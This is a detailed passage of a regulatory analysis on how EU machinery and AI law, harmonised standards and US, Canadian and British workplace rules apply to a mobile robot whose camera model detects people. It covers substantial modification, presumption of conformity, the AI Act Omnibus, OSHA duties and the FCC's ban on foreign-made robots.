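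Whether section 1.1.9 covers the camera model's weights depends on the design. The weights are clearly critical if the model alone protects people, but the manufacturer may be able to leave them off the list if a scanner and monitor provide the protection. In either case, a properly signed update that makes the model worse probably isn't corruption, because it installs the software the manufacturer intended.

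Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and it names AI-specific threats, including data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Like Article 14, it no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the Commission until 2 August 2028 to set replacement requirements. These must also reflect the AI Act's articles on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, which should bring machinery law closer to the AI frameworks.

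Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties start in December 2027. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. It isn't clear whether this will still apply to robots, because their cybersecurity duty will come from the Machinery Regulation. The Commission could clarify this in its delegated acts.

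### Substantial modification

If somebody substantially modifies a machine, that person takes on the manufacturer's duties, including the conformity assessment. Three EU laws use the term, and each defines it differently:

| Law | When a change is substantial | Changes the manufacturer planned |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | It creates a hazard or increases a risk, and this requires either protective devices that involve changing the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength | Not substantial |
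| AI Act | It affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or changes the intended purpose | Not substantial if the original assessment covered them |
| Cyber Resilience Act | It affects compliance with the security requirements for the product, or changes the intended purpose | Can be substantial |

The Machinery Regulation has the narrowest definition of substantial modification. The factory would make such a modification, and become the manufacturer, if it retrained the camera model on its own images, the new model missed more people, and the factory had to wire an additional scanner into the safety controls. If the robot's original manufacturer had planned the retraining, the same drop in performance would not count as a substantial modification. The original manufacturer would still be responsible for a defective product, and any new robots it ships with the new model have to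 meet the requirements from the start.

Under the AI Act's definition, a manufacturer benefits from describing future updates in advance, for example by specifying the tests that every new model must pass. The Commission doesn't have to include that definition in the machinery requirements, because it isn't among the provisions they must reflect.

### One retraining of the person detector

Suppose the manufacturer retrains the camera model with 5,000 new pictures of people in dark overalls. In tests, misses per million encounters change as follows:

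| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| People in dark overalls | 60 | 15 |
| People carrying large boxes | 10 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 85 |

The new model is four times as likely as the old one to miss somebody carrying a box, a common sight in a parts store, but anyone who looked only at the total would release it because it is better on average. The new model may also be slower, which an accuracy test would not reveal. If it takes an extra 0.1 seconds to recognise a person, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second and a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second come 0.31 metres closer in that time.

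The amount of work depends heavily on whether the camera model carries out the safety function. (The model in this example is far too weak to do so, but a much better one would need the same checks.)

| Document | If the camera model alone protects people | If a scanner and monitor protect them |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | Collision risk for each group of people and each condition | Whether the camera model still only adds protection |
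| ISO 13849-1 | Validation of the whole safety function | Nothing, if the monitor's assumptions still hold |
| ISO 10218 and ISO 3691-4 | Protective distances, if the response time changed | Nothing, on the same condition |
| TR 5469 | Evidence for usage level A1 | Whether level C still applies |
| IEC 62443 | Threat model, training data and update path | The same |
| Machinery Regulation | Software version, log, protection against corruption, technical documentation | Log and documentation, if the model affects safety at all |
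| Cyber Resilience Act | Security risk assessment; whether the change is substantial | The same |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI risk assessment, if the change is significant | The same |
| NIST framework | Measure 2.6 (safety), 2.7 (security) and 2.11 (bias) | The same |

The scanner saves the manufacturer most of the machine safety work but almost none of the other work. A single set of tests, with results broken down by what people wear and carry, could still provide evidence for most of the rows. IEC 62443 and the Cyber Resilience Act require separate evidence, such as who supplied the 5,000 pictures and who could alter them.

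The manufacturer also has to protect the old model, which it keeps in case the fleet has to revert to it. The old version's valid signature means it passes every authenticity check, so an intruder who could reinstall it would bring back a known weakness. The robot should therefore accept an older version only with a separate authorisation.

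## How a standard gains legal force in the European Union

From 7 September 2026, the authorities had to presume that a robot arm built to the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 met EU machinery law, for every legal requirement the standard covers. Until then, the manufacturer had to prove this for itself. The presumption applied because the European Commission had published the standard's number and title in the EU's Official Journal, though the standard itself had not changed.

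### From a legal requirement to a presumption

European standards supply most of the technical detail behind the mandatory requirements of machinery law, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency. A standard gains legal effect in five steps:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, which lists subjects and deadlines.
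2. Their committees write a standard, or adopt one from ISO or IEC, and add an annex that links its clauses to the legal requirements.
3. The Commission assesses the standard with the help of consultants.
4. If the assessment is positive, the Commission cites the standard, which means publishing its reference in the Official Journal.
5. From that day, products that meet the standard have a presumption of conformity.

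The European Commission explains that this presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. If an inspector doubts that the robot's arm stops quickly enough, the manufacturer can point to the standard. The inspector can then overturn the presumption only with evidence that the arm does not meet the legal requirements.

The presumption of conformity covers only the hazards that the standard addresses. ISO 10218 leaves out driving hazards, so following it creates no presumption about how the robot behaves in the aisles. Manufacturers also have to take account of the state of the art, which can advance beyond a cited standard. IBF Solutions' *Current developments regarding ISO and IEC standards in the EU Official Journal* argues that companies often overestimate the presumption for this reason.

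Under this procedure, private committees write texts that have public legal effects. Commission officials attend the meetings of the European AI standards committee but don't draft the standards. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has called for more openness about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The procedure may change, since *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed replacing the 2012 regulation on which it is based.

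### Annex ZA, a mapping with legal consequences

The annex that links clauses to legal requirements is called Annex ZA in CEN's standards and Annex ZZ in CENELEC's. It is a mapping, like the tables that companies draw up for themselves. One row might pair the law's requirement for an emergency stop with the clauses on emergency stops. Only the European edition includes the annex, so a manufacturer that buys ISO 10218 from ISO gets the technical clauses without it.

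Most rows of an Annex ZA would count as "supports (example of)" under NIST's IR 8477, because a manufacturer may meet the requirement in another way. Unlike a row in an ordinary crosswalk, a row in Annex ZA also means that meeting the listed clauses is enough to meet the requirement, to the extent the row states. Once the Commission has cited the standard, the authorities have to start from that assumption.

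If Annex ZA doesn't list a requirement, following the standard gives no presumption of conformity with that requirement, and the manufacturer needs other evidence of compliance.

Fabiano (2026), in *Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method*, treats "bounded presumption of conformity" as a different kind of link between laws from a plain reference or an overlap in substance. He checks each link by reconstructing it from the other law's side. Across 14 legal instruments around the AI Act, he found six wrong article numbers and three inaccurate descriptions of a link's legal character. A compliance team could check its own table mapping standards to laws the same way, starting once from the standard and once from the law.

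### ISO 10218 and the copyright dispute

The Commission took 19 months to cite the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, mainly because of a dispute over who may read standards for free. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of an organisation, founded by the American campaigner Carl Malamud, that had asked the Commission for copies of some harmonised standards. The court considered such standards part of EU law, because citation gives them legal effect. CEN and CENELEC's national members then set up websites where people can read some cited standards for free.

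ISO and IEC, which own the copyright in many of these texts, went to court. They argued that the Commission had not checked whether there was an overriding public interest in publication, had infringed their copyright and had failed to inform them beforehand. While the dispute lasted, CEN and CENELEC stopped proposing standards that originated with ISO or IEC for citation. Such standards make up about a quarter of the 800 on the machinery list.

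Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee, told IBF Solutions that ISO 10218 had received a positive assessment in 2024, after "a great deal of effort". The CEN-CENELEC website nevertheless stated that no citation of the standard was expected. The missing citation was therefore not evidence that the standard was poor or had failed its assessment.

The Commission and ISO settled in October 2025, and CEN began submitting ISO standards again on 20 October. Assessment takes about seven months, so the March 2026 update of the machinery list contained none of them. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) then listed both parts of ISO 10218, along with the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, which covers where to put protective devices.

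Until then, robot manufacturers had to choose between the 2011 edition, which gave them a presumption of conformity, and the 2025 edition, which was a better guide to the state of the art. A cautious manufacturer could follow the 2025 edition and explain in its technical documentation how the robot met each legal requirement, but that is roughly the work a presumption is supposed to save.

The September decision adds the 2025 editions to the list without removing the 2011 editions, so manufacturers can currently use either to gain a presumption of conformity with the Machinery Directive of 2006. The decision also repeals the entire list from 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive. By then, the 2025 editions will have given that presumption for 135 days.

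### The list for the new regulation

A citation under the directive doesn't carry over to the regulation, so the Commission has to publish a new list. On 21 October 2026, IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation* reported that the Commission expected to publish it before the end of the year and to include the vast majority of the standards on the old list. The new list doesn't seem to have appeared by early December.

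The regulation keeps most of the directive's requirements, but some of its requirements are new or substantially different, such as section 1.1.9 on protection against corruption. CEN and CENELEC's technical committees are therefore carrying out a gap analysis. For each standard, the committee picks out the new or changed requirements that matter for that type of machine and checks the existing clauses against only those requirements.

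Where a standard has gaps, the Commission plans to cite it with restrictions, much as the British government has done for household shredders. In October 2026 the Commission showed its expert group on machinery possible restrictions for EN 1417:2023, which covers mills that press rubber or plastic between two rollers. These concern protection against corruption, the reliability of control systems and the risks of moving parts. A company that follows EN 1417 would still be presumed to meet the other requirements the standard covers, but would have to show separately that, for example, its software is adequately protected.

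ISO 10218 could get a similar restriction, because its checksums don't provide all the evidence of software changes that section 1.1.9 requires.

Standards on the newest subjects are further behind. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) include among their priorities safety functions that use machine learning, protection against corruption, and autonomous mobile machinery, all of which concern the example robot. CEN and CENELEC had one year, until 20 January 2026, and missed that deadline for some subjects. Follow-up standards are due by January 2034.

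If the new list is late, the robot's manufacturer can still assess its own robot and declare that it meets the regulation, but without a presumption of conformity. The supplier of the robot's laser scanner may have a bigger problem, because manufacturers of devices that detect people may assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Without a cited standard, a supplier that sells the scanner separately as a safety component would need an outside body to examine it.

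### Self-evolving behaviour

An outside body must examine some products, whatever standards the manufacturer follows. The Machinery Regulation has six categories of such products, according to a European Parliament summary. Four are mechanical, including vehicle servicing lifts. The fifth is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and the sixth is machines with built-in systems of this kind, though the outside body examines only those systems. The law firm Baker McKenzie includes AI-related machinery among the additions to the directive's old list.

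The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and people disagree about whether the term includes a model that stops learning before it goes on sale, as the example robot's camera model does.

*Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, by the testing company Intertek (2025), favours a broad reading. Intertek thinks the capacity to adapt is what matters, and that a pre-trained model may count if it shows adaptive behaviour in operation. One argument for this reading is that the narrow one leaves the category nearly empty since, as Intertek acknowledges, only a small share of AI applications keep learning during use. The reasons for wanting an outside examination also apply to a frozen model, because no engineer specified its behaviour and nobody can fully predict it.

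The regulation's wording supports a narrower reading. Its rules on risk assessment cover hazards that are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale "as an intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour. This passage, which IBF Solutions quotes, makes most sense if the behaviour changes after the sale. "Adaptive behaviour" is also too loose a test. A frozen model meets it by responding differently to different images, but a simple speed monitor also meets it by responding differently to different distances, and nobody would call the monitor self-evolving. Intertek would probably get more work if the broad reading prevailed.

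The narrow reading fits the text better, although the broad one may better serve the rule's purpose. Even on the narrow reading, a manufacturer could not avoid the rule just by freezing each version. If the robots sent their images to a server that retrained the model every night and installed it without anyone's approval, the system as a whole would be evolving by itself. The manufacturer of the example robot, however, chooses the training data, tests the new model and decides whether to release it, so its updates are ordinary changes to a product.

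The answer also affects whether the camera model is a high-risk AI system. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, AI in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions: it is a safety component or is itself the product, and the product law requires an outside body to assess it. For the example robot, only the rule on self-evolving behaviour could create that second condition:

| | Camera model alone protects people | Scanner and monitor protect people |
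|---|---|---|
| Frozen models count as self-evolving | Outside examination; high-risk | Manufacturer assesses the robot itself, if the camera model has no safety function |
| Frozen models don't count | Manufacturer assesses the robot itself; not high-risk under Article 6(1) | Manufacturer assesses the robot itself; not high-risk under Article 6(1) |

The case in the lower left cell is worrying because a trained model would be the only thing protecting people from the robot, and no outside body would have to check it before the sale. The manufacturer would still have to meet the essential requirements.

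The upper right cell depends partly on how the manufacturer describes the camera model. In 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act's definition of a safety component. Under the amended definition, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Functions that serve only automation, convenience or better performance don't count as safety functions.

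A manufacturer could say that the camera model slows the robot early to avoid abrupt stops that shake the load. But TR 5469, the ISO and IEC report on AI in safety functions, puts the model at level C because it provides additional risk reduction. If the manufacturer's technical documentation says the model provides additional risk reduction, it comes close to stating a safety purpose under the AI Act. The engineers and lawyers should agree on the description before either files it.

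The amended definition also still covers any component whose failure endangers people or property. The vision-language-action model could be such a component even though its purpose is automation. It would probably still not be high-risk under Article 6(1), because the rule on outside examination applies only to systems that ensure safety functions.

### Machinery moves to Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in products under Section A, alongside the product law. For products under Section B, which includes laws on cars and aircraft, EU lawmakers build the requirements into the product law instead. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B on 27 July 2026.

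For AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine, only these parts of the AI Act remain:

- Article 6(1), which determines whether the AI is high-risk.
- Article 60a, on testing in real-world conditions.
- Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws and set transitional rules and reviews.
- Articles 57 to 59, on supervised trials known as regulatory sandboxes, but only once machinery law includes the high-risk requirements.

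If the AI in a machine isn't high-risk under Article 6(1), the Act's general rules still apply to it. These include the bans on certain uses and a duty, which the Omnibus softened, to support the AI literacy of staff.

The delegated acts that are to fill the gap will amend Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, log keeping, monitoring and incidents. They are due to apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk requirements start to apply to products still under Section A.

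*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another two. The Commission would therefore have to adopt the acts by the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the date, and manufacturers might then have only four months with a final text. If the acts are late, the AI Act's own requirements won't apply in the meantime, because the Omnibus has already exempted machinery from them.

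EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, stresses in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the regulation's existing requirements apply from 20 January 2027 in any case. EUROGIP expects the effect of the change to depend on what the delegated acts contain.

### The arguments over the move

Industry argued that machinery and other regulated products already faced demanding safety laws, and that the AI Act would add duplicate work and cost. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) describes how the European Parliament took up this argument and tried to exempt all 12 product sectors. Most governments were unsympathetic, but the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, personally lobbied them and the Commission, against the wishes of his Social Democratic coalition partner. Negotiations were deadlocked at the end of April 2026. Germany then won the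 support of France and Italy, and on 7 May the negotiators agreed to remove only machinery from the AI Act's main framework.

The machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation.

The complaint about duplication is only partly convincing. The AI Act already required providers of AI in Section A products to use the product law's assessment procedure, and it let them combine AI risk management with their existing processes. EUROGIP nevertheless lists avoiding separate conformity assessments for the AI and the machine as a benefit for manufacturers. The Omnibus describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", a few paragraphs before it warns of overlaps in machinery.

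Industry had a stronger argument against having two sets of requirements and standards. A manufacturer had to read both, work out whether the Machinery Regulation's log of software versions could also serve as the AI Act's log of events, and possibly convince two authorities. A single well-written requirement would be easier to follow and enforce.

Caroli lists the objections to giving each sector its own AI rules. The rules could diverge between sectors, the standards committees and the Commission would have more work, and companies wouldn't know what the law required of them until the new requirements arrived. The final deal limits these problems by confining the change to one sector and setting a deadline, but it doesn't remove them.

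EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, wanted lawmakers to reject the deal. In *AI Omnibus deal*, EDRi argues that machinery law deals with physical safety and was never meant to cover the full range of harm from AI. AI in machines can also affect how fast people work, which tasks they get, how closely their employer monitors them and whether they can challenge a decision. EDRi fears that these effects will be harder to catch if companies describe the systems as automation or optimisation, which are among the purposes that the Omnibus excludes from what counts as a safety function.

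Some of these systems remain under the AI Act, because its separate list of high-risk uses includes monitoring workers and allocating tasks based on their behaviour. But a robot fleet might learn to deliver parts every 40 seconds instead of every 60, so that the people at the machines have to keep up. The list of uses may not apply, because nobody intended the robots to manage workers, and the robots have not hit anyone. EDRi's objection is strong in this case, because the faster pace could still be stressful and machinery law would probably deal with it only through its ergonomics requirements.

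The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called in 2022 for a separate EU directive on algorithmic systems at work. The Omnibus strengthens the case for one, because the delegated acts don't have to reflect Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. The Machinery Regulation would be an odd place for such a duty anyway, because it mainly governs how companies design and sell machines.

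The delegated acts will also have to deal with fundamental rights, since the AI Act's requirements protect them, but the Commission's power is to add "health and safety requirements". A requirement to test whether the camera model misses wheelchair users more often than other people would fit easily, because a wheelchair user the model misses could get hurt. It is less clear that the Commission could use this power to limit how long the robot keeps images of the staff.

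### EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001

On 14 October 2026 the Commission cited a standard under the AI Act for the first time. The standard, EN 18286:2026, covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of companies that provide high-risk AI. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July, so the citation came only three months later.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes a framework for governing, documenting and controlling an AI system throughout its life, in any sector. For the robot manufacturer, this would mean recording, for example, who may release a new camera model and how the company follows up reports that the model missed a person, but the framework doesn't set a required detection rate.

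According to IBF Solutions, following EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. The legal basis is slightly puzzling because the European Commission, in its standardisation request for the AI Act, describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which excludes Article 17. Before the standard was cited, Adam Leon Smith wrote in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that it would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17.

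ISO/IEC 42001, the better-known standard for AI management systems, gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The European Commission explains that the standard's goals and definitions don't match those of the quality management system in Article 17 of the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 serves the company's own objectives, whereas the Article 17 system must ensure that the company complies with the Act. The Commission therefore asked for a new standard instead of citing the existing one.

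CEN's adoption of the text as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Neither does a certificate, because the presumption comes from meeting a standard cited in the Official Journal of the European Union. A sales brochure that presents an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of compliance with the AI Act is therefore wrong. A company can still reuse much of its document control, training records and internal audits for EN 18286.

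In early December 2026, the standards most relevant to the robot stood as follows:

| Standard | Cited under | Presumption |
|---|---|---|
| EN ISO 10218-1 and -2:2025, industrial robots | Machinery Directive | Until 20 January 2027 |
| EN 18286:2026, AI quality management | AI Act | For the AI Act requirements it covers, which don't apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery |
| prEN 18228, AI risk management | Nothing; still a draft | None |
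| EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, AI management systems | Nothing | None |

### What the interim presumption attaches to

The Omnibus is meant to connect the two sets of standards for a transitional period. New Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation requires authorities to presume that high-risk AI systems meet the requirements of that regulation's Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems" if they comply with standards cited under the AI Act. This presumption lasts until the Commission cites standards on high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation itself.

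Annex III doesn't yet contain requirements for high-risk AI systems, which the delegated acts are supposed to add. EUROGIP treats the presumption in Article 20(10) as an interim measure until the Commission adopts those acts. The wording better fits a later period, when the new requirements are in force but CEN and CENELEC haven't finished the machinery standards for them. On that reading, the presumption has no effect today.

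A more generous reading would attach the presumption to existing requirements that are relevant to AI, such as those on self-evolving behaviour or the record of software versions. This would give manufacturers something to rely on from January 2027. However, Annex ZA of an AI Act standard links its clauses to articles of the AI Act, so a manufacturer would need a second table linking those articles to sections of Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. Chaining two mappings is risky even when both exist, and there is no official text to base the second one on until the delegated acts exist.

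The presumption can't sensibly cover all of Annex III, because a company with good quality management under EN 18286 could then claim that its robot's brakes are presumed to work.

Which reading is correct has little practical effect for now, because EN 18286 is the only standard cited under the AI Act and Annex III does not require a quality management system. It will matter more if the Commission cites standards on AI risk management or logging before August 2028. A robot manufacturer that wants to use those standards before then should follow them for their technical content and separately show how the robot meets each requirement in Annex III.

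## Robots and AI under United States, Canadian and British rules

A factory in Ohio can buy the example robot and switch it on, and nobody has to show a public authority that it meets a robot safety standard. American workplace law mainly binds the employer, which has to keep workers safe whichever machine it buys. Canadian provinces also put most of the duties on the employer. In the EU, the manufacturer has to assess the robot before selling it. Britain has kept a version of that system and accepts the EU's mark.

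### The American employer's duties

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces federal workplace safety law, which applies directly to the Ohio factory. (States such as California and Michigan run their own programmes, which must be at least as effective.) OSHA calls its rules "standards", but they are binding law, unlike the standards of ISO. None is specific to robots, according to OSHA's *Robotics* page as it stood in August 2026. Three general provisions do most of the work:

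| Provision | What the employer must do | On the example robot |
|---|---|---|
| Machine guarding rule | Protect people from dangerous moving parts | Keep hands out of the gap between the arm and a workbench |
| Lockout rule | Cut off the energy and lock the switch before servicing | A technician padlocks the power switch before changing the gripper |
| General duty clause | Deal with recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm | Stop the robot from driving into people |

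The guarding rule is "very performance-based", according to an interview in the trade magazine Control Design. It specifies the result that employers must achieve and leaves much of the method to them. The guard must not depend on workers' skill or attention, so a warning light on a robot arm would not be enough.

The lockout rule is stricter about method. Push buttons and control circuits don't qualify as ways to isolate energy, so a protective stop doesn't count as lockout, even at PL e. A mapping that equates the two could get a technician killed. However, the rule exempts minor adjustments that are a routine part of production if other measures protect people effectively. A reliable protective stop could be one of those measures.

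The general duty clause covers hazards that no specific rule addresses. To prove a violation, OSHA has to show four things:

- The hazard existed in the workplace, and employees were exposed to it.
- The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
- The hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm.
- A feasible measure would have removed or substantially reduced it.

### How a voluntary standard becomes evidence

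A consensus standard, which is voluntary and written by an industry committee, can help OSHA with the second and fourth points. If a committee of robot makers and users describes a hazard, an employer can't easily argue that the industry was unaware of it. If the standard also describes a remedy that other companies use, the remedy is probably feasible. Departing from the standard is not a violation in itself, and the employer can respond that the standard doesn't fit its robot or that another method protected people equally well.

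OSHA's technical manual for inspectors has a chapter on industrial robots that draws partly on consensus standards. The chapter is not a rule, as the law firm Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots* points out, but OSHA may use it as the basis for a citation (a formal notice of a violation, usually with a fine) under any of the three provisions. A recommendation from a robot standard can therefore affect employers that don't have the standard.

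The robot standards have no clause on trained models, so they are weak evidence that the industry recognises a hazard such as a camera model missing people in dark overalls. But the employer's own knowledge also counts. If the manufacturer's handbook discloses the weakness, or the factory lists it in its AI risk register, OSHA could use that document to show that the employer recognised the hazard. An AI risk framework can therefore help prove a case against an employer that identifies a risk and does nothing about it.

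### A death at a car parts factory

In June 2016, an assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a car parts manufacturer in Cusseta, Alabama. Regina Elsea, who was 20, went into a robot's enclosure with colleagues to clear a fault. The robot restarted and crushed her. OSHA cited Ajin for repeatedly failing to follow the lockout rule, among other violations, and proposed fines of about $2.5 million for Ajin and two staffing agencies. In 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty to causing Elsea's death by wilfully violating the rule. Its sentence included a $500,000 fine and $1 million in restitution to her estate.

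OSHA based its lockout case on its own binding rule, so it did not need a robot standard to show that the hazard was recognised. A consensus standard would matter more if the example robot hit somebody in an aisle, because the guarding and lockout rules contain little about driving.

OSHA has to prove its case in either situation, and the employer can contest a citation before an independent review commission. The duties apply from the first day the robot runs, and an inspector may visit before anyone gets hurt, for instance after a complaint. But the employer doesn't have to submit a risk assessment before switching the robot on, so an outsider may first examine the robot's safety only after a serious accident.

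### R15.06 and the example robot

ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, published by the automation industry trade association A3, is the American adoption of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. A mapping to the technical clauses of ISO 10218 should apply to R15.06 almost unchanged, but its legal meaning does not carry over, because no American authority has to presume that a robot meeting R15.06 is safe.

The additional American part, which covers requirements for users, may be the most useful to the Ohio factory because the user is usually the employer, and OSHA can cite employers.

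OSHA's robotics page still listed the 2012 edition in August 2026. Newer editions usually protect people at least as well, but the lower default performance level for small, slow Class I robots is an exception. An employer with a Class I robot should keep the reasoning behind the robot's performance levels on file, in case an inspector checks the robot against the 2012 edition. The example robot's arm is in Class II, so the change doesn't affect it.

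The United States also has a standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, with a category for a mobile base that carries a manipulator. The compliance team could start its American mapping there and avoid some of the work of combining ISO 10218 with ISO 3691-4.

### Test laboratories and lawsuits

The nearest thing to an outside safety examination in the United States is electrical testing. OSHA's rules generally require electrical equipment to be approved by a nationally recognised testing laboratory. These laboratories are private bodies, such as UL, that OSHA has accredited for particular tests. UL 1740 is a test standard for robots. The manufacturer usually arranges the testing before the sale, but the employer breaks OSHA's rules if it uses equipment without the necessary approval. A laboratory's label is good evidence about the risk of shock and fire, but not about how often the camera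 model misses people.

The manufacturer's main legal risk is being sued under state product liability law after an accident. Workers' compensation insurance usually prevents an injured worker from suing the employer, so the worker sues the company that made or integrated the robot. The worker must prove in court that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

In most states, including Ohio, the manufacturer may show the jury that the robot met R15.06. This helps the defence but doesn't settle the case, since a jury can decide that the whole industry's practice was inadequate. A manufacturer sued in Pennsylvania could lose the use of this evidence. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let jurors hear that a scaffold met industry standards, in a claim that the scaffold's design was defective.

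The NIST AI framework is voluntary, like the White House accord, and California's SB 53 binds only large developers of frontier models. A lawyer for the injured worker could still argue that a careful manufacturer would have tested the camera model on different groups of people, as Measure 2.11 suggests. The framework sets no error rate, so the argument would depend on expert witnesses. A 2025 Texas law gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognised AI risk framework. But the law mainly prohibits things like intentional discrimination by AI, so the defence would not help a manufacturer sued over a crushed foot.

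### A robot that may not enter the market

The United States can bar a robot from its market because of where it was made, even if the robot meets every safety standard. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and other communications equipment, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them, and equipment on the list cannot get it.

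The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026), the notice that also covers robots, bases the decision on a finding by national security agencies. The agencies warned that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" the robots or use them to spy on Americans, and that relying on foreign production makes the supply chain vulnerable. The FCC had no discretion to reject the finding.

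The ban covers mobile robots. According to the law firm Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*, the definition includes humanoids, four-legged robots and autonomous mobile robots, and one criterion concerns abilities such as navigation and obstacle avoidance. The example robot is probably covered if it is made outside the United States. A foreign-made arm bolted to the floor would not be covered, even if it ran the same vision-language-action model.

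The notice covers robots based on where they are made, so an American company that builds its robots abroad also faces the ban. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, the rule names no country, but people widely understand it to target China. As written, it applies equally to robots made in Germany and China.

According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the ban applies only to new models. Companies may keep importing and selling models the FCC has already authorised, customers may keep using them, and sales to the federal government are unaffected. *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that security updates for authorised devices may continue until 2029. A manufacturer that plans to retrain its camera model every few months should find out whether the retrained versions qualify as security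 updates.

A manufacturer can avoid the ban by persuading the Department of War, before the sale, that its robot or class of robots does not pose these risks. Meeting IEC 62443 might support the application, since that series also covers intruders taking control of equipment, but it does not earn an exemption. The compliance team should record the FCC rule outside its safety mapping, as a condition for entering the market, because no clause in ISO 10218 or the NIST framework could satisfy it.

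### Canada

Canadian workplace safety law is mostly provincial. The national robot standard is CSA Z434, whose 2014 edition is based on the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 with Canadian changes. It is voluntary unless a law refers to it. Some provinces name it in their regulations, so employers there have to follow it.

Ontario requires a pre-start health and safety review for certain equipment, including machines that rely on light curtains or area scanners to stop them. A robot whose laser scanner triggers a protective stop would probably need one. An engineer examines the installation before anyone uses it and reports what the employer must change to comply with the province's rules. The employer keeps the report and must show it to an inspector who asks.

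The employer may not need the review if it has documents showing that the equipment meets current applicable standards. CSA Z434 can therefore work in Ontario somewhat like the EU's presumption of conformity, except that it mainly benefits the employer. Asking the manufacturer for the documents before buying may save the employer from paying an engineer to reconstruct them.

A modification to the equipment can require another review. If the camera's AI model were the only thing protecting people, replacing it would arguably count as a modification, although the rules were written for physical equipment. Canada has no federal AI law that would settle this, because a bill to regulate high-impact AI systems lapsed in January 2025.

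### Great Britain and the 2011 robot standard

In Great Britain, the manufacturer has to show that a robot is safe before selling it. The requirement comes from the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008, which implemented the EU's Machinery Directive and which Britain kept after leaving the EU. The manufacturer has to meet the essential requirements, compile technical documentation, carry out the right assessment procedure and sign a declaration. Manufacturers assess most machinery themselves, and the authorities may ask for the evidence later.

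Designated standards do the same job in Britain that cited standards do in the EU. BSI proposes standards, and the government publishes references to those it accepts. Anyone who thinks a standard is inadequate normally has 28 days to object, according to the UK Government's *Designated standards* page. The Department for Business and Trade's *Notice of Publication 0139/26* (2026) restricts the standard for high-pressure water jet machines after an objection, partly because the standard doesn't adequately cover the reliability of the controls that start the jet.

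The same notice, from 8 August 2026, still lists the 2011 editions of both parts of ISO 10218, not the 2025 editions. In late November the British government had no proposed changes to the machinery list open for comment, so it looks unlikely to designate the 2025 editions before late December. The list is more current for control systems and driverless trucks, with the 2023 editions of ISO 13849-1 and ISO 3691-4 respectively.

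BSI sells the 2025 edition as *BS EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), but the BS prefix does not make it a designated standard. A robot arm built to that edition has had a presumption of conformity in the EU since September, but has none under the purely British route. Few manufacturers need to worry about this, because Britain also accepts machinery that meets EU rules and carries the CE mark, the manufacturer's sign of conformity with EU law.

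### What changes in January 2027

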